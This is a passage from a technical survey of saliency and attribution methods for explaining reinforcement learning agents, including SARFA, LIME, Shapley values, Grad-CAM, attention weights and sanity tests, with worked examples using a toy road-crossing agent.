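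The Q-value of one action is a poor guide to why the agent preferred that action to the others. Removing a ghost may raise the Q-values of all four directions by the same amount. The ghost then gets a large score, although it had no influence on which way the agent turned.

### SARFA and the chosen action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) address this problem with SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so scores based on Q-values or on the value of the position mark it as important. Removing a black pawn on c6, by contrast, makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive.

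SARFA first turns the Q-values into shares with softmax and measures how far the share of the chosen action drops:

Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a),

where s′ is the altered position. If all Q-values fall by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0, which deals with the queen. To deal with the pawn, SARFA sets the chosen action aside and applies softmax to the remaining ones, before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how much these remaining shares differ, and is 0 if they are identical. SARFA converts it to K = 1 / (1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the other actions shift among themselves. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

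S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean is low whenever either quantity is low. A drop of 0.4 scores 0.57 if the other actions keep their proportions (K = 1), but 0.31 if D is 3, which makes K 0.25.

Whether the pawn should get a low score depends on the question. SARFA is designed to leave the pawn out, which helps someone who asks what makes the move to b6 good, because the pawn would distract them. But the pawn may be the answer to why Stockfish didn't play to b4.

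Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles, some with a map of the solution move and some without:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Score of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Score of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper describes the maps in the last row as marginally better than no map, but these figures contradict that. In a second test, three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA reached 0.92 on a measure of how likely a marked piece is to score higher than an unmarked one. Both tests show that SARFA picks out the pieces that good players consider important, which makes its maps plausible and useful as hints. However, the experts judged the position without knowing anything about Stockfish's computation. The version of Stockfish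 used here also doesn't learn. It combines a hand-made evaluation with search, but the paper also includes maps for a trained chess network.

For Atari, the evidence consists of pictures. On Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, SARFA marks smaller regions than the blur score of Greydanus and colleagues. Puri and colleagues judge that the extra regions marked by the blur score are irrelevant to the action, but they give no measurements to support this. A map that marks smaller regions is not necessarily more faithful.

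### Replacement scores for the road-crossing agent

At gap 3 and speed 2 with a coin in view, the road-crossing agent waits with probability 0.62. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The coin is removed, and each of the other inputs is set to a value that might remove a reason for waiting. The SARFA column uses the agent's unrounded action probabilities as the shares.

| Change | Probability of waiting | Half the squared logit change | SARFA |
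|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from 3 to 6 | 0.08 | 4.5 | 0.71 |
| Speed from 2 to 1 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Coin removed | 0.73 | 0.125 | −0.24 |

The gap ranks first in all three columns. The squared score makes the coin look like a weak reason for waiting, although it was a reason to go. SARFA's result for the coin is negative, outside the range of 0 to 1 that Puri and colleagues intended, because removing the coin makes the chosen action more likely. K is always 1 here because the agent has only two actions. After SARFA sets the chosen one aside, only one remains and its share can't change, so for such an agent SARFA is just a rescaled drop in the chosen action's probability.

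### LIME

Scores for one change at a time say nothing about changes in combination. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that alters many inputs at once and summarises the results in a formula. They called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It produces a surrogate, but one that has to match the original model only near a single input. To explain an action in situation x, LIME works as follows:

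1. Make many altered copies of x, each with a random selection of changes.
2. Run the policy on each copy z and record the output f(z), such as the probability of the chosen action.
3. Give each copy the weight w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Choose the few inputs, at most K of them, that best account for the outputs.
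5. Fit a linear formula g to these inputs so that the weighted error Σ w(z)(f(z) − g(z))² is as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the saliency scores. Ribeiro and colleagues state the general objective as minimising L(f, g, w) + Ω(g), where L is the error near x and Ω penalises complexity. In their linear version, Ω is zero if g uses at most K inputs and infinite otherwise. A formula over thousands of pixels would be unreadable, so LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then switches patches on or off, greying out those that are off.

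Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME for classifiers, but *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies it to policies by treating each action as a class. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) uses LIME on four game-playing agents, covering parts of the frame with black patches and taking between 1,000 and 3,000 samples per map. A map took at most 3.87 seconds with large patches, but could take over 33 seconds with a method that cut the frame into many small ones.

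*Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2025) applies LIME outside games, to an agent that controls a radar. In each 2.5-second cycle, the agent decides how long to track each of up to five known targets and how long to scan for new ones. It observes 16 numbers: two coordinates and a tracking cost for each target, plus a penalty that keeps it within its time budget. LIME drew 10,000 altered inputs and fitted a linear formula for the tracking times. Distant targets are harder to track, so distance and tracking cost rise together, but LIME varied them independently. Many of the altered inputs therefore described combinations that the radar would rarely or never encounter, such as a distant target with almost no tracking cost.

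Lu and colleagues' version alters only the other 11 numbers and uses a second neural network to predict the five costs from them. The average difference between the formula's action and the agent's fell from 2.27 to 1.95. If these figures are in seconds, both are large, since no tracking time can exceed 2.5. The researchers also used the formulas to control the radar, refitting them for every decision. The improved version scored about 44,900, more than the agent's 43,900. As with the pruned trees, a high reward is weak evidence of how well the formulas explain the agent.

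Because LIME draws its samples at random, a second run can give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, since distant samples get little weight. But *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) warns that small variations in the samples can produce drastically different formulas, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fits. Users can check how much the explanation varies by repeating the fit with new samples. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that the policy may be strongly nonlinear even close to x, in which case no linear formula fits. A large remaining error on the samples suggests this problem.

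### Why the two rankings differ

The road-crossing agent's logit for going is already a linear formula. If LIME uses this logit as the output and fits all three inputs, it returns weights of 1 for the gap, −2 for the speed and 0.5 for the coin. LIME therefore ranks speed first, whereas replacement ranked the gap first.

Both rankings are correct. LIME's weights give the effect of one unit of change, and one unit of speed moves the logit twice as far as one cell of gap. The replacement scores give the effect of a particular change. Widening the gap from 3 to 6 cells moves the logit by 3, while reducing the speed from 2 to 1 moves it by only 2. An engineer worried about a small error in the speed sensor needs LIME's weights. The replacement scores are for finding out whether a wide gap or a slow car would have done more to get the agent moving.

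LIME's ranking also depends on the units. If the agent measured the gap in blocks of three cells, the weight for the gap would be 3 and the gap would come first, although the agent would behave as before. LIME can reproduce the replacement ranking if it uses the on/off form that it uses for images, with "off" meaning gap 6, speed 1 and no coin. The fit would then give −3 for the actual gap, −2 for the actual speed and 0.5 for the coin.

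LIME's weights also depend on whether it fits the probability or the logit. The first extra cell of gap lowers the probability of waiting by 0.24, but the third lowers it by only 0.11, because softmax flattens out as the probability nears 0. If LIME fits the probability, the weight for the gap therefore depends on how widely the samples vary it. And if K is 2, LIME will probably leave out the coin, as the small trees did.

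### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Changing one input at a time fails when two causes are each enough for the action, as at gap 1 and speed 3 with no coin. The gap and the speed would both score zero on whether the action changes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing inputs in combination. They treat the inputs as players in a team and divide the team's result among them. The share of input i is

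φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where n is the number of inputs, v(C) is the result when only the inputs in the set C are known, and the sum covers every set C that leaves out i. This amounts to revealing the inputs one by one in every possible order and averaging how much input i adds when its turn comes.

In the example, let v be 1 if the agent waits and 0 if it goes, and let an unknown gap count as 6 and an unknown speed as 1. With both unknown, the agent goes. Revealing either input makes it wait, and revealing the other then changes nothing. Averaging over both orders therefore gives each input a share of one half. The shares always add up to the difference between v with all inputs known and v with none known, which LIME's weights in general do not. However, the number of combinations doubles with every added input, and the radar agent's 16 inputs already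 have 65,536.

Most applications average over the values that unknown inputs could take instead of using a fixed replacement. Suppose all 36 situations are equally common. The logit for going is then −0.25 on average and −0.5 for the original wait at gap 3, speed 2 and coin 1. The Shapley values that add up to the difference are −0.5 for the gap, 0.25 for the coin and 0 for the speed. LIME ranks the speed first, but its Shapley value is 0 because 2 is the average speed and learning it does not change the expected logit.

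### What the Shapley values should explain

The popular software package SHAP approximates Shapley values for any model, and several groups have applied it directly to an agent's policy or value function. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, object that these groups never worked out what the results mean for an agent. SHAP also treats inputs as independent, which causes the same problem as with the radar.

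Their strongest objection is that Shapley values for a value function can explain the prediction correctly without explaining the agent's behaviour. In a small grid world where the best move is always north, the value of going north is 8 in the two squares of one row and 9 in the two squares of the next. In a square in the first row, the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5, because learning the row lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would have gone north and earned 8 whether or not it knew the row. Features that do affect the agent's choice can also score zero. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal player always draws, so the predicted value never changes and every square scores zero, even the two that force the player to block.

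Beechey and colleagues accept that Shapley values for the policy explain the agent's action, but say they don't explain how well it performs. They describe an agent at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. The agent turns left only if it sees a road sign. The sign rightly gets a large score for the action, but it contributes nothing to the agent's success.

To explain performance, SVERL-P hides some inputs in the current state and replaces the policy there with its average over the states the agent visits that match the known inputs. The total reward that follows is v(C). Some inputs get negative scores. In one grid world, knowing only the y coordinate makes a wrong turn more likely, so the agent would do better knowing neither coordinate. In a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states, one square stood out in two successive positions, and it was the only one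 that could reveal exactly where the second mine was.

A person who asks "why did you turn left?" at the junction should hear about the sign, but SVERL-P would give the sign a score of zero because it measures how much information is worth rather than what produced the action. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats behaviour, outcome and prediction as separate targets of explanation. Beechey and colleagues calculated all their values exactly, which would take too much computation for most real tasks. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) outlines a sampling method but does not test it.

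### Replacement values and unfamiliar inputs

The choice of replacement value can change how the inputs rank. If the gap is replaced with 4 instead of 6, the probability of waiting falls only to 0.38, and speed ranks first. With a value of 5, the two inputs tie. None of these values is neutral, so a saliency map is incomplete without its replacement values.

With images, the replacement is a colour or a blur, and its effect is harder to predict. Huber and colleagues found that a map's test results depended on whether they had used black, grey or a blur to make it. Black seems a natural choice for Atari because most backgrounds are nearly black, so a black patch looks like a deleted object. Deletion also can't reveal the importance of something absent. Puri and colleagues note that an empty square or file can be the reason for a chess move. SARFA would have to add pieces to find such reasons,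 but it only removes them.

Some replacements produce inputs that did not occur in the agent's training. Removing a king creates an illegal chess position, which Puri and colleagues had to rule out, and removing the paddle from Pong creates a screen that the game never produces. A trained network still returns an output for such an input, but its training included no rewards for acting in that situation. Suppose the road-crossing agent had been a network trained on roads where cars at speed 3 were always at least four cells away. Setting the speed to 3 at gap 3 would then show how the network extrapolates, and the result could be large, small or of the wrong sign.

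Beechey and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over states that the agent visits. But realistic replacements can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. For example, a policy might ignore coins on a road where a coin appears exactly when the car's speed is 1. Anyone who knows about the coin then knows that the car is slow, so the coin and the speed get equal Shapley values when a slow car comes. Changing the coin alone would show that the policy does not use it, but it would also create a situation that never occurs on that road.

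## Gradients, Grad-CAM and attention weights

Anyone with access to a network's internals can make a saliency map without choosing replacement values for parts of the input. The map can use gradients, which measure how steeply an action's score rises with each pixel, or the weight an attention layer gives to each part of the screen. Both are fast to obtain and don't require showing the agent unfamiliar pictures, but they don't necessarily show what produced the action.

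### The slope of a score

The gradient of an action's score with respect to a pixel is how much the score changes per unit of change in that pixel, for a very small change. Software computes it by working backwards from the output through the layers, as in training. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the pixels, whereas blurring needs a separate run for each patch.

The road-crossing agent's logit for going is a linear formula, so its slopes are the same everywhere and equal LIME's weights: 1 for the gap, −2 for the speed and 0.5 for the coin. In a neural network the slopes vary with the input, and a slope measured at one frame may not hold for larger changes to that frame.

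This leads to an error known as saturation. At gap 6 and speed 1 with a coin, the probability that the agent goes is 0.99. Another cell of gap could hardly raise that, so the slope of the probability with respect to the gap is only 0.011, compared with 0.235 at gap 3 and speed 2. A gradient map of the probability would make the wide gap look almost irrelevant, yet at a gap of 1 the agent would have waited. Taking the gradient of the logit instead fixes this case, but units inside a network can saturate too. If a network takes in the gap only through one unit, and that unit reaches its maximum at 4 cells, the slope at gap 6 is 0 for every output.

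Gradient maps of images are also noisy. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared several methods on agents that played Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest. Plain gradients mixed the important features with so much noise that the researchers considered them poorly suited to finding faults. One likely reason is that each pixel has its own slope, and neighbouring pixels of the same ball can have quite different slopes. Greydanus and colleagues had objected that gradients can pick out changes with no physical meaning. For example, a gradient measures the effect of slightly brightening one pixel of a ball, which does not happen in the games.

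Rosynski and colleagues got their most stable maps from guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass. Many network units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output 0 for negative ones. Guided backpropagation sets every negative gradient to 0 as it passes back through a ReLU, to show the features that the unit detects and leave out those that suppress it. The result is therefore no longer the slope of the score. Critics have argued from randomisation checks that guided backpropagation mostly traces the edges in a picture, but Rosynski and colleagues dispute this.

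Their best evidence comes from debugging one of their own networks, which scored over 3,000 points despite programming errors. The network had a value stream, which estimates how good the situation is, and an advantage stream, which estimates how much better each action is than the others. The maps showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream. By following this up, the researchers found a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the two streams merged, neither of which they would have noticed from the score.

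### Which score to differentiate

A classifier's saliency map usually explains the score of the predicted class. An agent can have several scores to explain, and the map depends on which one is used.

Using the logit of the chosen action as the score gives a blank map when the road-crossing agent waits, because the logit for waiting is always 0 and so all its slopes are 0. Only differences between logits affect the action, so the right score here is the logit for waiting minus the logit for going. Its slopes are −1 for the gap, 2 for the speed and −0.5 for the coin. With more actions, subtracting each alternative's logit from that of the chosen action gives a separate map for each alternative, which suits questions like "Why left and not up?"

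The gradient of the chosen action's Q-value can be large for a feature that raises all the Q-values equally, which is the weakness SARFA was designed to fix. The gradient of the difference between two Q-values does not have this problem. The gradient of a critic's value estimate shows which features affect the reward the agent expects, but those features may not affect its choice of action, as with the wall in CoinRun.

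### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, slides small pattern detectors over the picture. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works with these grids instead of single pixels:

1. Run the network on the frame and choose a score y, such as the logit of the chosen action.
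2. Compute the slope of y with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ in one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
3. Average the slopes over the Z cells of each map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps up and keep the positive part: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the frame and lay it over the picture as a heatmap.

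The averaging in step 3 smooths out noise, but it can also remove the reason for an action. For example, suppose an agent moves right in a frame with only two cells, left and right. One feature map detects pellets. It has a value of 4 in the right cell, and its slope is 0.5 in both cells. Another detects enemies and has a value of 3 in the left cell. Its slope is 1 in the left cell, because an enemy there is a reason to move right, and −1 in the right cell, because an enemy there is a reason not to. These slopes average to 0, so the heatmap shows only the pellet, even though the enemy added 3 to the logit and the pellet added 2. This matters less for a classifier, since a dog's label doesn't depend on where it is in the image, but an agent's action often depends on where things are.

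Step 4 hides evidence against the action, and step 5 cannot add detail that the grid lacks. If the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 12 by 12 pixels of an 84-by-84 frame, so the heatmap can't separate a ball from a paddle right next to it. Earlier layers often have finer grids, and Rosynski and colleagues got their best Grad-CAM maps from the first convolutional layer. Maps from higher layers showed positions less exactly and were more often inverted, with the important objects dark and their surroundings bright. But early layers detect simpler patterns, so their maps are further from the features the agent uses to make its final decision.

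### Grad-CAM on Atari agents

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied Grad-CAM to the action logits of agents with both a policy and a critic. In step 4 they used a function that compresses negative values instead of deleting them. They compared a fully trained agent with one trained for at most half as long. They used frames from a game that a person had played, so that the frames would favour neither agent.

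In Pong, the less trained agent's map highlighted the ball as the agent moved up to meet it. The fully trained agent had found a shot that won every round and mostly waited to repeat it. In the shooting game BeamRider, both agents fired all their torpedoes at the start. When the researchers ran the fully trained agent on 300 frames with unused torpedoes, its map centred on the torpedo icons in the corner of the screen. The agent chose an action that fires a torpedo in 219 of those frames. This suggests that the agent fires whenever it sees the icons, and removing them would test that.

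In Seaquest, the agent died because it never surfaced for oxygen, and its Grad-CAM map did not mark the oxygen bar. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the agent had never connected the bar with the end of the game. The agent's behaviour supports this, but Rosynski and colleagues found that Grad-CAM also failed to show the oxygen bar for their own Seaquest agents, and they list this as a disadvantage compared with guided backpropagation. The absence of a feature from a Grad-CAM map is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores it.

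Some of the maps highlighted almost everything except the moving objects. Weitkamp and colleagues offer possible explanations, for example that the BeamRider agent was predicting where enemies would go next. A fault in the method is at least as likely, given the inverted maps that Rosynski and colleagues saw. Weitkamp and colleagues present only example pictures and leave quantitative evaluation to future work. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes a similar Atari study by Joo and colleagues, who concluded that Grad-CAM is more useful to experts than to the general public because people need background knowledge to interpret the maps.

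### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it passes back shares of the score instead of slopes. In its basic form, LRP divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. For the road-crossing agent at gap 3 and speed 2 with a coin, the logit of −0.5 splits into 3 for the gap, −4 for the speed and 0.5 for the coin. These shares compare each input with 0, so LRP still has a replacement value here, although nobody chose it and a gap or speed of 0 never occurs on this road.

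*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP because its maps tend to be sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than repeatedly changing the input. The paper adds up the relevance of all the pixels in an object, such as the paddle in Pong, and tracks the totals for a fixed set of inputs as training proceeds. Since the inputs stay the same, any change in the totals must come from the network rather than the object's size or colour. The paper acknowledges that the totals cannot establish whether the policy uses an object, so it combines them with tests of behaviour.

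### Attention inside the agent

Attention weights are part of the computation that leads to an agent's action, unlike slopes and relevance shares, which the agent does not compute when it acts. An attention layer takes a list of items, such as words or regions of the screen. It compares a query vector with each item's key vector and turns the results into weights with softmax. It then adds up the items' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like a ready-made saliency map.

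An attention weight measures how much of an item enters the weighted sum, not how much the item affects the action. Suppose two items have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and before weighting they would add 0 and 10 to an action's logit. After weighting, the first item adds nothing and the second adds 1.

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an Atari agent that receives the screen only through attention. Convolutional and recurrent layers turn each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. A second recurrent network, which chooses the actions, produces four queries from its previous state and receives a weighted sum of the grid for each. Summing discards the cells' positions, so each cell also includes a fixed code for its location. Across 57 games, the agent's median score was 407% of the human level, compared with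 285% for the better of two networks without attention.

The attention weights usually peaked on the player, the enemies and the score. In Space Invaders, they also peaked on empty spots on either side of the player's ship. When a bullet crossed one of these "trip wires", the agent moved away. Deleting objects from the screen could not have revealed these spots, because they contained no objects.

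Mott and colleagues tested whether the attention weights show what the agent uses. In one test, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to 0 and let the agent play four games. Its performance did not get worse, which is good evidence that the agent gets its information from the highlighted cells. In another test, they inserted a fish into the Seaquest picture at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The weights moved to the fish, and the agent approached it and fired. Because the fish was only pixels, the shot did not destroy it, so the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent reacts to new enemies, but an agent without attention might do the same.

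With the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list, however, each cell draws on at least 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame and, through the recurrent layer, on a wider area of earlier frames. The attention weights show which cells the policy read, but not which pixels determined the cells' contents.

### HEX-RL and the facts in a graph

Attention weights are easier to interpret when they apply to facts than when they apply to patches of pixels. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) introduces HEX-RL (Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning), an agent for text adventure games such as *Zork*. As the agent explores, a language model answers questions like "What am I carrying?" from the game's text. The answers are stored in a knowledge graph as facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The agent divides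 the graph into the attributes of objects, the things it carries, the objects in the room, and other information such as location. Attention layers weight the entries in each part, and a template turns the facts with the largest weights into sentences. When the agent takes an egg, for example, the explanation is "egg is interactable".

The architecture does not guarantee that these facts caused the action. The attention over the four parts adds its result to a vector that already summarises the game's text and the whole graph, so information can reach the policy without passing through the attention weights used in the explanation. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, by contrast, all visual information goes through attention.

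Peng and colleagues compared HEX-RL with four other agents. The table shows each agent's score as a share of the maximum for each game, averaged over the nine games.

| Agent | Average at the end of training | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (LSTM-A2C) | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| Graph (KG-A2C) | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| Graph (SHA-KG) | 27.2% | 33.1% |
| Graph (Q\*BERT) | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| HEX-RL, game reward only | 27.2% | 33.9% |
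| HEX-RL, extra reward for new facts | 28.2% | 35.8% |

HEX-RL's best score was the highest, but its average was lower than Q\*BERT's. The claim that it performs about as well as the other agents is fair, though none of them makes much progress in most of the games.

Forty people, mostly unfamiliar with the games, compared the graph facts with phrases from the game's text selected by the network's attention. They preferred the graph facts on all three questions, which covered confidence in the agent's choice, understanding why the agent made it, and human-like thinking. The differences were significant, although some participants found the graph explanations robotic. These ratings measure plausibility, since people who see only the game and two sentences can't know which facts influenced the network. An intervention test would delete "egg is interactable" from the graph and check whether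 the agent still takes the egg.

HEX-RL also explains how an action serves a later goal. It searches recorded games for steps that depend on each other, and finds, for instance, that in every game where the agent opened the egg, it had taken the egg first. A language model trained on human play then helps filter these steps, keeping those a person would be likely to take. People rated these longer explanations higher than the step-by-step ones for showing how the actions served the goal, and about the same on the other questions. But the dependency is a fact about the game, so it shows why taking the egg was useful, not whether the agent took it for that reason. The filter also favours explanations that sound human, because it is based on human play.

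### The dispute over attention as explanation

Peng and colleagues describe the facts with the highest attention as those that most influenced the action. Researchers studying text classifiers had already disagreed about whether attention weights justify such claims. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly used bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. The attention weights apply to these vectors, each of which may contain information about the whole text.

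Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as gradients do, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For an LSTM reading film reviews, the correlation averaged 0.37. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information between words. Rankings based on deleting one word at a time also agreed only weakly with the LSTM's attention. The gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed much better with each other than with attention, though Jain and Wallace do not treat either as the truth.

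They then changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the network. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output nearly the same. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered weights emphasised "was", but the prediction stayed at 0.01. One exception was when a network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then did change the output, possibly because a few words provided most of the evidence.

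Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network learns to compute attention weights together with everything else, so weights invented separately for each text do not belong to any trained model. They also argued that the existence of one explanation does not make another false. In their experiments, they first made all the weights equal. This barely changed accuracy on two news tasks, so little can be learned about attention from those tasks. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without deliberate changes. On the diabetes task, the weights varied considerably for patients without the diagnosis, which makes the altered weights there less striking.

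Next they trained complete networks to reproduce the original network's predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. Finally, they used attention weights from different sources in a simple model that processes each word independently of its neighbours. The table gives its F1 scores, which measure accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

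| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, while the alternative weights were usually much worse, so attention had learned something about which words are informative. But a word can be informative for the task without having determined a particular prediction. The networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend differently are also different models and may work differently inside, so their existence does not show that the original network's attention weights misdescribe it. The shuffling experiment is more relevant to faithfulness because it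 intervenes on the network being explained. Its weakness is that shuffled weights, like a blurred or blacked-out screen, create conditions that the network did not meet in training. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights at least rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They removed vectors by setting their weights to 0 and rescaling the rest. In networks that attend to whole sentences, removing the most heavily weighted sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of documents, perhaps because other sentences contained the same evidence. They then removed vectors in order of weight until the decision changed, and compared this with removal in order of gradient. For 10 of 16 models, the gradient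 order required fewer removals in more than half of the documents. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their results give little reason to rely on attention alone when gradients are available.

### Transformers

Those experiments used older networks with one or two attention layers. A transformer, the design behind current language models, stacks many layers, each with several sets of attention weights. After a few layers, the vector at a word's position contains information from other words, so a large weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone.

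Some researchers have tried to correct the weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposals, including one by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the size of the vector each weight multiplies. This would fix the earlier example, in which an item with a weight of 0.9 contributed nothing. The paper also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why the faithfulness of attention matters when saliency methods exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews evidence that attention in transformers follows the grammatical structure of sentences, which could help to explain how a model works in general. It also cites an overview of the debate, which found that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested experimentally whether explanations based on attention help people to understand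 a model, and concluded that attention should not serve as an explanation.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) introduces ExpNet, which learns to combine a transformer's attention patterns into a score for each word. It is trained on words that people marked as the reasons for an answer. The paper favors agreement with people over tests that remove words, because deleting words creates unfamiliar inputs and because a network with redundant pathways may give the same answer without an important word. Removal tests do have these problems, but agreement with people does not solve them. If a transformer reached the right answer through an irrelevant word, training would still reward ExpNet for highlighting the words a person would have used.

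## Testing saliency maps against the agent's behaviour

Saliency methods often disagree about the same frame, and there is no record of which pixels mattered to check them against, so researchers test maps indirectly. Some tests run automatically over thousands of frames and check whether a map depends on what the network learned, or whether the marked pixels affect the network's output. But people also use maps to support broader claims, such as that an agent aims at gaps in a wall. To test those claims, an experimenter has to change the game.

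### Randomising the weights

A map that explains what a network learned should change when the network's weights change. Adebayo and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2018, and Huber and colleagues applied it to Atari agents. The test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. After each step, it compares a new map of the same frame with the original. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced maps for image classifiers that depended little on the learned weights. Such a map may outline the objects in a picture neatly even if the network has learned nothing.

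Failing this test counts heavily against a method, but passing it shows little, because a method that gives wrong scores can also pass. Suppose a method mixed up the road-crossing agent's weights, using the coin's weight to score the gap, the gap's weight to score the speed and the speed's weight to score the coin. Giving the agent new weights would change the map completely, so the method would pass even though all three scores were wrong.

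Huber and colleagues tested five methods that change the input and score the effect, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. Most produced maps that depended on the learned weights, but the maps from the blur score of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was made random. This is a serious fault, since the output layer turns the network's internal features into a choice of action. Blacking out the patches instead of blurring them made no real difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the squared changes for all actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. The sum probably caused the fault, because a patch that strongly affects the last hidden layer will tend to produce a large total change, whatever weights connect that layer to the actions.

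The test can also raise false alarms. LIME did well on two of its three measures of similarity, but its maps hardly changed on the third, which compares the edges in the two maps. This is probably because LIME uses the same patches whichever network it explains, so the borders stay in place even when the scores inside them change.

### Uncovering pixels in order of saliency

An insertion test starts with a fully covered frame and uncovers the pixels in steps, the most salient first. After each step, the researchers record the agent's score for the action it chose on the full frame. If the map is right, the score should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve of score against pixels uncovered. A deletion test starts with the full frame and covers the most salient pixels first, so the score should fall quickly.

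The result depends on which values replace the hidden features. Suppose the road-crossing agent is at gap 3 and speed 2 with a coin in view, and the test starts from gap 6, speed 1 and no coin. If a map ranks the gap first, then the speed and then the coin, the test restores them in that order. The probability of waiting after each step is 0.27, 0.73 and 0.62, an average of 0.54. A map that ranks the speed first gives 0.12, 0.73 and 0.62, an average of 0.49, which is a worse score. If the test starts from gap 4 instead, the first map still averages 0.54, but the second averages 0.62 and scores better. A map made by replacing the gap with 4 also ranks the speed first, so a map has an advantage when the test uses the same replacement values that were used to make it.

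Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it closely resembles the way these methods make their maps. In their insertion test, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They ran it with black pixels covering the frame and again with random pixels. From their deep Q-networks, they recorded the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value on the full frame, and the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the alternatives.

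The comparison included the blur score, SARFA and LIME, as well as Occlusion Sensitivity, which slides a small square over the frame, and RISE, which covers the frame with many random masks and averages the results. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept those that did best on the insertion test itself while taking no more than about three seconds per map. The table shows the best method in each case, with the score of a random map in parentheses.

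| Game | Q-value, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q-value, random cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
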